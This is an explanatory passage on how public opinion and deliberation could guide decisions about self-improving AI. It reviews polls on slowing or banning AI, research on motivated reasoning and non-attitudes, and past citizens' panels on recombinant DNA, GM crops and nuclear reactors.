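Governments often hope that people will agree once they know more. Early surveys on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, encouraged this hope because people who knew something about it tended to like it. The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues suspected instead that people who liked new technology were more likely to read about it. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) reports their experiment with about 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Half read only a bare definition, and the rest also read a balanced account of possible benefits and risks.

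The researchers first measured each person's values. In the group that read only the definition, about 61% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, whether they favoured free markets and traditional authority or equality and collective responsibility. Among people who read the balanced two-paragraph account, the estimate rose to 86% for the first outlook and fell to 23% for the second. Kahan uses the term "cultural cognition" for the tendency to fit beliefs about risk to the values of one's own group. It is closely related to rational ignorance, since one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it.

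Kahan and another team extended the idea to climate change in 2012, with a survey of 1,540 American adults. Disagreement was largest among people who did best on a test of scientific knowledge and arithmetic, though it should have been smallest among them if ignorance were the cause. Egalitarians with high scores were slightly more worried about climate change than egalitarians with low scores, while people with the opposite values were less worried if they had high scores. The survey measured people only once, so it could not show that learning science had made them disagree more.

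Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to support their politics. Kahan's group showed 1,111 adults a table of invented results and asked what it meant. When the table concerned a skin cream, numerate people usually interpreted it correctly. When the same figures concerned a ban on handguns, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans in 2023, and other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results.

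Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook also question whether group loyalty is the cause. People who start with different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Someone who has learned to distrust chemical companies has reason to take a warning about nanoparticles more seriously than her neighbour does, even if she doesn't care what her friends think. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A warning from someone on the listener's own side might help if the problem is loyalty, while stronger evidence should eventually bring people together if the problem is prior belief.

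Education divides people on only some subjects. In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported that better-educated and more scientifically literate Americans in a large national survey were more polarised about climate change, human evolution and stem-cell research. They found little sign of this polarisation over genetically modified food or nanotechnology. The split over nanotechnology that Kahan's team had produced in an experiment had apparently not developed among the public, perhaps because no political party had taken up the issue.

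### Giving the informed more say

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks evidence like this counts against letting everyone vote on equal terms. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. He argues that the defendant could fairly object, and so could anyone living under a government that incompetent voters chose. In his view, when the stakes are high, people have a right to competent decisions from anyone who exercises power over them, including voters.

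Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, could take several forms. Voters might have to pass a test, or those who pass might get extra votes. In another version, everyone votes and also answers a quiz and questions about their background. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if everyone had scored full marks. This version is meant to answer the objection that a test would give more power to already privileged groups, because the calculation keeps each group's share of the electorate the same.

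Condorcet's arithmetic does not settle whether this would be an improvement. A majority of five independent experts, each right 80% of the time, is correct 94% of the time, which is more often than the 101 citizens but less often than the 1,001. If shared errors limit the citizens' majority to 75% accuracy, the experts do better, unless the experts share errors too.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that how well a group solves problems depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. She draws on a mathematical model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which each problem-solver improves on a solution until they get stuck. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, so under certain conditions a random group gets further than a group of the best. Since nobody knows which ways of thinking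 future problems will call for, Landemore concludes that it is safer to include everyone than to rely on a small group of experts.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the model's result follows almost entirely from its conditions. One condition is that whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, someone in it can find an improvement. Brennan similarly objects that real voters often share the same prejudices and do not solve problems together. These are strong objections to using the theorem as proof that democracy outperforms experts, but they do less to weaken Landemore's practical point that a narrow group can overlook something obvious to outsiders.

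Estlund replies that people can reasonably dispute who the experts are. His reply is especially relevant to AI, where researchers at frontier companies and academics tend to disagree about how easily AI research can be automated. A knowledge test could cover basic facts, such as what a training run is, but not whether self-improvement will keep accelerating, because nobody knows the answer. It would also favour people who work in the industry, many of whom own shares in it. And a perfect score would not show how much danger a person should accept on other people's behalf.

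### What should carry over to self-improving AI

Rational ignorance should apply to AI almost unchanged, since reading about AI takes at least as long as reading about insurance. Voters will also lack a relevant record to judge by, which is one of their usual substitutes for study. Downs expected them to judge a party mainly by what it had done in office, because a record consists of facts rather than promises. Californians in 1988 had paid insurance premiums for years, but nobody has lived with full recursive self-improvement. An AI company's good record with weaker models is little evidence of how it would handle far more capable ones.

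Cues are likely to work less well for AI than they did in California, where everybody could guess why an insurer would oppose lower premiums. When Amodei asks for a speed limit, a voter could conclude that the danger must be real, since the limit would also slow his own company. Or she could agree with Karpf that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic. Experts do not provide a simple cue either, because they disagree about several separate questions. But Lupia's work suggests how to make cues more reliable. Embedded evaluators could check what a company says, and the law could punish false statements. In his theory, a cue can also be more reliable if the speaker gives something up to send it. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run is more informative than an essay in favour of pacing, although the rise in its share price makes it hard to judge how much the company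 gave up.

It is less certain that information will divide people. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment shows that a division could form quickly, but the later survey shows that one need not form. Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so support for strict limits was not then confined to one political side. If the parties adopt opposite positions on pacing, voters can simply follow their party and will have less reason to examine the evidence themselves.

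Experts could admit uncertainty without losing much of the public's trust, at least if they use numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more. METR's statement that neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising is therefore a sensible way to inform voters. Open disagreement between experts is harder to present. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and concluded that disagreement tended to lower trust, whereas error ranges usually did not.

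People who are still confused when they vote may reject whatever the ballot proposes. Burnett and colleagues found that supporters of renewable energy were much more likely to vote against the measure than opponents were to vote for it. They suggest that many people vote no as a defence against complicated proposals, though some may have had good reasons to dislike this one. If voters reacted the same way to a ballot on AI, the effect would depend on what it proposed. Rejecting a law to slow down AI research would let companies continue at full speed, while rejecting a proposal to allow full recursive self-improvement would hold them back.

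## What polls show about self-improving AI

Pollsters have often asked whether AI is developing too fast, but rarely about AI that improves itself. Answers to the general question are still relevant, because pacing, a pause and a ban would each slow AI down. But they are a poor guide to which of the three people want. The share who want development to stop ranges from about a fifth to almost two thirds, depending largely on which other answers the pollster offers.

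### The closest questions

ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, commissioned the most direct poll question about self-improving AI. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online on January 16 and 17, 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, and 60% supported prohibiting AI smarter than humans.

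ControlAI's summary gives the percentages but not the exact questions, so readers can't tell from it whether YouGov explained recursive self-improvement or mentioned any benefit of allowing it. Even the word "prohibit" can affect the answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of Americans thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group thought it should forbid them. The poll is also old, since YouGov conducted it a month before Anthropic launched its coding agent.

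The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The main result, which the institute released with its statement on superintelligence, was that 64% would either wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never allow it (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). For expert-level AI, 40% wanted a halt until developers could prove it safe and controllable, and another 17% wanted it never to be built.

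The public has to decide about the process of self-improvement, and superhuman AI is one possible result. Someone could want a ban on superhuman AI and have no opinion on whether Claude should write its successor's code.

### Slow down, stop or add safeguards

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stricter oversight of AI, tested how much the alternatives matter. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it gave 1,007 likely US voters from online panels three pairs of policies and asked which they preferred in each pair. The policies were:

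- no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they do with AI and no extra rules for developers;
- required safeguards, with developers having to prevent extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control;
- a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's AI, until research proves that such systems would be safe.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and safeguards to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

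Support for almost identically worded bans therefore differed by 42 points. Voters may still have been consistent, since someone who likes safeguards best and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation but safeguards over the ban. Even so, supporters of a ban can truthfully quote 63% and opponents 21%.

In September 2026, pollsters offered more moderate choices. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down.

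| Poll | What people could choose | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or required safeguards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing down or two other options | 30% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
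| ControlAI, January 2025 | A prohibition on AI that could recursively self-improve | 63% |

The three results above 60% come from questions that offered no moderate alternative. When people could choose to slow down or require safeguards, no more than 30% wanted to stop. The polls also differ in country, date and what would stop, so the table is only a rough guide.

The three pairs in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) do not present regulation together with the argument against it, although the institute says its central questions did. The safeguards option mentions bioweapons, but the no-regulation option mentions no benefit, such as faster medical research. When other questions in the same poll included objections such as red tape and slower innovation, between 59% and 71% of respondents supported government testing or review. Those are still clear majorities, but the 78%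 figure is probably due in part to the wording.

### What mentioning China changes

President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Some pollsters have included this concern in their questions. In a Fox News survey described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have favored the first option, since few people would object to being "careful".

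Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Support was weaker, with 55% in favour and 26% against, when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries and included the objection that China would continue without restrictions.

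A majority still seems to favor caution when a poll mentions China, though perhaps a smaller one. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention China to only one half. Comparing different polls cannot isolate that effect.

Americans also care about which country leads in AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at six or higher. But among those who named an institution they would trust to run very capable AI, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership.

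None of these questions described the conditional pause that Anthropic said it would join. People unwilling to fall behind China might accept a pause that China also observed, and people who support a pause in principle might doubt that anyone could enforce it.

### Opinion in other countries

Most of the polls on the pace of AI development come from the United States and Britain, although people everywhere would share the worst risks of self-improvement. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

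Pew found that only 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with roughly half of Americans, so a worldwide vote held now would include many people who knew very little about it. Pew did not survey China, but the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG did. Their survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation.

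An Australian survey in early 2024 asked more directly about catastrophe, and about 80% of respondents agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, and none of the three surveys asked how fast AI should improve. The American majority for slowing down also may not extend to countries such as South Korea or Kenya.

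### Findings that hold across wordings

Few Americans want AI to develop faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between September 24 and 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. This poll is among the more reliable ones because AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling rather than from volunteers, and it asked a simple question.

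Other pollsters found similar majorities. In a May poll by YouGov for The Economist, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6% too slowly. Similar views date back to at least August 2023, when 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down, according to a poll included in a compilation by Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules.

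Support for rules is equally consistent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favoured strict regulation because of the risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Democrats and Republicans differ more on the pace of development than on rules. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both considered human control a high priority.

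Americans do not agree on who should be in charge. Only 24% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. But 39% of people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 63% of voters in the undated Fox News poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations.

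In September 2026, Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat, launched an organisation that commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that respondents from both parties wanted the American public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide the future of AI. This is weak evidence that people want a referendum or a citizens' panel, because almost any alternative looks good compared with billionaires. Half the voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast, but they ranked it last of 13 issues they cared about.

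People who want a slowdown may have little interest in recursive self-improvement. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job losses were the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% nationally. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. A government could respond to fears about jobs with retraining and wage support without slowing self-improvement at all. Majority support for "slowing AI down" doesn't show which of these problems people want solved first.

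### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

People's views on the pace of AI development depend partly on what they think is coming. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, compares how the company's staff and US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups broadly agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

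The gap was even larger for people's own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers expected the same. The Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) lists samples of 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. It reports that staff expected AI to handle 75% of their working time on average, while American workers expected 28%. The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% from the staff's answers and 5.4% from the public's, which would still be roughly double the country's usual growth rate.

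Among both Anthropic staff and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about how capable and useful AI will become, and less about what effects that would have. If so, members of the public who came to share the staff's forecasts might also become more worried about the consequences.

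The public is not necessarily wrong where its expectations differ from the staff's. The staff see unreleased models and use AI all day, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many own shares in it. The outside experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower progress. The public may also find it harder to catch up with the staff over time. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view.

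The public's expectations about AI change with the question. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% thought that expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and the same share thought that superhuman AI would arrive within five. A year later, Anthropic found that only 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Expectations are unlikely to have fallen during a year of rapid progress, so many people probably have no firm forecast and respond to the wording of the question.

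### Opinions that the question creates

The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for survey answers from people who had no opinion beforehand. He studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private companies, so many people switched sides and back again that their answers looked random.

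George Bishop and his colleagues tested this directly in the late 1970s by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same pattern with a real but obscure bill on agricultural trade. About three in ten people gave an opinion, but only about one in ten did when the question invited them to say they had none.

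In 1995, The Washington Post asked a national sample about a law that did not exist, and 43% gave an opinion. The newspaper told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the law and others that Republicans in Congress did. With this information, more people gave an opinion, and they tended to follow their own party.

Some people who give unstable answers do have views, however. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse found came from vague questions rather than a lack of views. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later proposed that most people hold several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone may hope that AI will cure cancer and also fear that it will escape human control. That person would probably sound more fearful if a question mentioned bioweapons than if it mentioned medicine.

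A rough calculation shows how far non-attitudes could distort the polls on AI. Suppose that a third of respondents have no opinion and agree with whatever the pollster proposes. If the total in favour is *T*, the share in favour among the remaining two thirds is

(*T* − 1/3) / (2/3)

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. If a third of respondents had no real opinion and all of them agreed, support among the rest would be 73%. Under the same harsh assumption, support for prohibiting recursive self-improvement in ControlAI's poll would fall from 63% to about 45%, a minority. If that third answered at random instead, half of them would be in favour, and support among the rest would be about 70%. Whether a poll overstates or understates support among people with real opinions depends on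 how the others answer, which the published percentages do not show.

Americans' general wariness of AI is probably a real attitude. It has lasted for several years and appears in polls by campaigners, universities and news organisations. People's choices among safeguards, a ban and no regulation are consistent with one another. Many also have first-hand experience of AI, which they could not have had of the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

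Opinions on recursive self-improvement are more likely to be non-attitudes, because the term is unfamiliar and most people have had little reason to study it. The RAND survey shows that people can support a general aim while being unsure about the means. Of its respondents, 78% rated oversight of the most capable AI at six or higher out of ten, but the most common answer on whom they would trust to run such systems was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences, though some who chose that answer may distrust every institution listed.

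Pollsters could find out more by offering an "I haven't thought about it" option, asking the same people again a month later, and giving each random half of the sample a different explanation of the self-improvement loop. If the answers changed easily, a government would have little reason to treat them as instructions.

### Surveys that inform people first

Another approach is to give people information before asking what they think. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation writes a briefing on a policy and has experts from each side check that it is accurate and balanced. Respondents rate arguments for and against the policy and then make a choice. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results from 1,202 US adults surveyed this way between July 30 and August 7, 2025.

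In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents judged arguments for and against making AI programs pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or medical treatment. Each argument for the proposal convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69%. The first argument in favour convinced 83% and the first against convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. In the end, 79% supported the proposal.

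This is better evidence of considered support than an answer to a quick question, because people backed the proposal after reading serious objections to it. But the programme did not ask for a decision before the briefing, so we can't tell whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Between March 2024 and 2025, support among briefed respondents went from 81% to 79% for testing, from 77% to 78% for government audits, and from 81% to 74% for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control.

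Education and knowledge of AI do not seem to make people less cautious. In the Maryland survey, 93% of people with postgraduate degrees supported testing, compared with 75% of those with no more than a high school education. The Future of Life Institute also found that people who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers and to want tighter safeguards. These are comparisons between different people, so they don't prove that teaching someone about AI would make her want stricter rules. As with nanotechnology, people who choose to learn about AI may differ from those who don't.

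The Maryland briefing informed respondents that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others consider this exaggerated, but respondents were not asked for a decision about self-improvement. Researchers could use the same method for a survey on that subject. They could explain the loop, present the arguments that progress will accelerate and that bottlenecks will slow it, and then offer all five courses, from no special limits to a ban. Asking half the sample for a decision before the briefing would show how the briefing changed people's choices.

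The Maryland survey took about 20 minutes, and respondents answered it alone. They could not ask an expert what a bottleneck was, challenge a claim, or hear how someone with a different job or a sick child saw the same choice.

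## Citizens' panels and their record with earlier technologies

Unlike the Maryland respondents, members of a mini-public have several days to question experts and one another before they answer. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 such panels worldwide but describe them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale. Some of these panels, and a few earlier ones whose members were not chosen by lottery, have considered technologies whose dangers experts disputed. Their record shows how ordinary people handled such questions and what governments did with their answers.

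### From the lottery to the final vote

Organisers first decide what question to put to the panel. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied these panels for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. They report practitioners' advice that the question should be short, state the trade-offs and need more than a yes or no answer. They also list problems that do not suit a panel, such as purely technical ones and those that need an immediate response. A panel is more useful when people have to make a choice and no option is clearly right. It would suit the choice among the five courses for AI self-improvement, which range from no special limits to a ban, but it would be too slow to decide whether to shut down a runaway model in an emergency.

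The lottery usually has two stages. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the wider population (Flanigan and Volić, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026), so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, region and education. Suppose half the population has a degree, but 800 of 1,000 volunteers do. A balanced panel of 100 needs 50 people from each group, so a volunteer with a degree has a 6.25% chance of a seat, and one without has a 25% chance. With many overlapping quotas, even finding out whether any panel can meet them all can be a hard computing problem. Organisers can use software to search for a lottery that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

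Members then receive briefing papers. In a deliberative poll, an advisory board of people with a stake in the issue, usually from opposing sides, typically checks that the papers are accurate and balanced. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the next steps. Organisers assign members at random to small groups, where trained moderators encourage the shy and restrain the talkative. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with differing views, who answer them in front of all the members. At the end, members privately fill in the survey again, whereas members of a citizens' assembly often vote on joint recommendations.

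In the OECD's cases, the average panel met for 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks, and 57% of panels paid their members or covered their expenses. Where the preparation time was known, almost all organisers needed at least five weeks before the first meeting, and about half needed 12 or more.

### How well a hundred people represent a country

Suppose that 60 of 100 members vote for pacing AI development. If the members were a simple random sample, the 95% range for the share of the whole population that would have voted the same way after the same process would be

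0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or about 50% to 70%. A majority that looks comfortable in the room is therefore only just distinguishable from an even split. With 1,000 members, the range would shrink to about 57% to 63%.

This formula treats members' answers as independent, but people who discuss an issue together influence one another. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each discussion group and *ρ* measures how much more alike answers are within groups than between them. If the groups have ten members and *ρ* is 0.1, the range widens to about 47% to 73%. Because this includes values below 50%, the majority could be on the other side.

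The formula also does not account for people who turn down the invitation. Quotas help only with the characteristics that organisers think to measure. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) simulated drawing panels from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents. Panels drawn with quotas for demographic characteristics and party reflected the pool's range of concern about climate change no better than panels drawn purely at random. A quota for climate concern itself reduced the error substantially.

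An organiser of a panel on self-improving AI should therefore ask volunteers what they think of AI and use their answers to balance the panel. Even this would not correct for the difference between volunteers and people who ignored the invitation letter.

### Cambridge and the gene-splicing laboratories

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an engineered microbe might escape and spread disease, while others considered the danger remote. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's home city, held two crowded hearings. It then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a board to study the matter.

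The board had to consider whether experiments at the second-highest of four levels of containment might harm public health in the city. City manager James Sullivan chose the members. In the City of Cambridge's letter setting up the board (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. The members included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor who was now a businessman, and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases.

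The board's members met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides like a jury, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day. In December they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the federal guidelines and some additional rules. When the board reported to the council in January, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to extend the moratorium by 90 days but had to settle for 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

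On February 7, 1977, the council voted nine to none to make the recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, test engineered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and include an outside member of the community on their safety committees. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and created a permanent city committee that could inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci voted in favour, although he had wanted to ban the research altogether. The process delayed the research by seven months, according to The Economist's *One city’s concern*.

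An official picked the board's members, so it was not a mini-public. It is still the closest of the four cases to a decision about AI self-improvement, because it concerned laboratory research rather than a product on sale. People from outside the field came up with specific safeguards, and the moratorium stopped the laboratories from settling the question while the board studied it. Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away. It is harder to say whether they made anyone safer, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than its critics had feared.

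### Denmark's consensus conferences

In the mid-1980s the Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. In 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It held others on genetically engineered animals in 1992 and on genetically modified food in 1999. According to Česnulaitytė, Danish consensus conferences peaked between 1996 and 2000.

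A conference usually had around 15 lay members. In the early years the board advertised in newspapers and chose a varied group of applicants. Later it sent invitations to a random sample. Members spent two weekends learning about the subject, writing the questions and helping to choose the experts. They then questioned the experts in public for a day or two and wrote a report, often working late into the night. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but not change its conclusions.

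After the 1987 conference, parliament left the genetic engineering of animals out of a new biotechnology research programme. That was an unusually direct result for a panel of this size, though some politicians may already have wanted the exclusion. Simon Joss, who studied the conferences' influence on parliament in the 1990s, found that most members knew about the conferences but that it was hard to isolate their effect on particular laws.

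The Danish format gives organisers less control over the panel's conclusions, because members choose the questions and help choose who answers them. In the OECD's cases, only 35% of panels had the right to request information and invite their own speakers. But a Danish panel of fifteen people is too small to represent a country statistically, so its report is better evidence of which arguments persuade attentive citizens than of public opinion.

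### GM Nation: the people who came and the people who were asked

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, called "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. An independent board ran it for about six weeks. Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or fill in a questionnaire. Nearly 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and more than half of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

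The organisers suspected that people with strong opinions would dominate the open debate, so they also recruited 77 members of the public who were not active on the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM crops, and met again. At first they were less hostile than people at the open meetings, and many were undecided. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks, though they also saw more merit in some possible benefits, such as new medicines and help for poor countries.

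That summer, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon separately surveyed a representative sample and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Opponents outnumbered supporters in the general public too, but the large undecided group was almost absent from the open debate. The 37,000 questionnaires were far worse evidence of public opinion than a random sample a thirtieth of the size, because collecting more answers doesn't correct for bias in who chooses to reply. An AI company that invited comments on its website would have the same problem.

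In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban. It approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, mainly because of field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. The maize's developer withdrew it within weeks, so no commercial planting followed. Opponents of GM crops largely got what they wanted, but the trials and the company's decision explain this better than the debate does.

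### South Korea's half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to stop the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The reactors were 28.8% complete and public opinion was split, according to IDE-JETRO (2018), a Japanese research institute. Moon suspended work for three months and left the decision to a deliberative poll. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the reactors' owner expected the suspension to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

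Pollsters first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. According to the case-study website Participedia, 5,981 of them (about 30%) were willing to take part; the committee drew 500 of these, balanced by gender, age and opinion of the reactors, and 471 completed the process.

During the 33-day process, members received a 70-page sourcebook, could watch 11 online lectures and met for a three-day forum. The committee wrote the sourcebook's factual chapters, and supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote one chapter. Half the copies reversed the order of these two chapters so that it would not favour one side. Experts checked the figures but none of the other claims. At the forum, members discussed safety, economics and other issues in groups of nine or ten, then put questions to both sides.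 Many complained that an hour per discussion was too short.

In the first survey, 36.6% of the members favoured finishing the reactors, 27.6% favoured abandoning them and 35.8% were undecided. When they had to choose at the end, 59.5% voted to finish them and 40.5% to abandon them. Both sides gained support, but the side that wanted to finish gained almost twice as much. The committee's chairman said people in their twenties and thirties were especially likely to change their minds (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The simple formula gives a range of about 55% to 64% for the vote to finish, all of it well above half.

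Power Magazine reported that 53.2% of the same members also wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% favoured no change and 9.7% an increase. Moon accepted both conclusions. He ordered construction to resume and asked people who had supported his election promise to respect the outcome, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

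Some of Moon's supporters thought the organisers had framed the question badly. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argued that members fell for the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of the money already spent on it. Part of this criticism is mistaken, because a partly built reactor costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so people could sensibly support completing these two and oppose any others. The article's criticism of the questionnaire is stronger. Members could support both finishing the reactors and gradually phasing out nuclear power, a compromise that may attract people simply because it lies in the middle.

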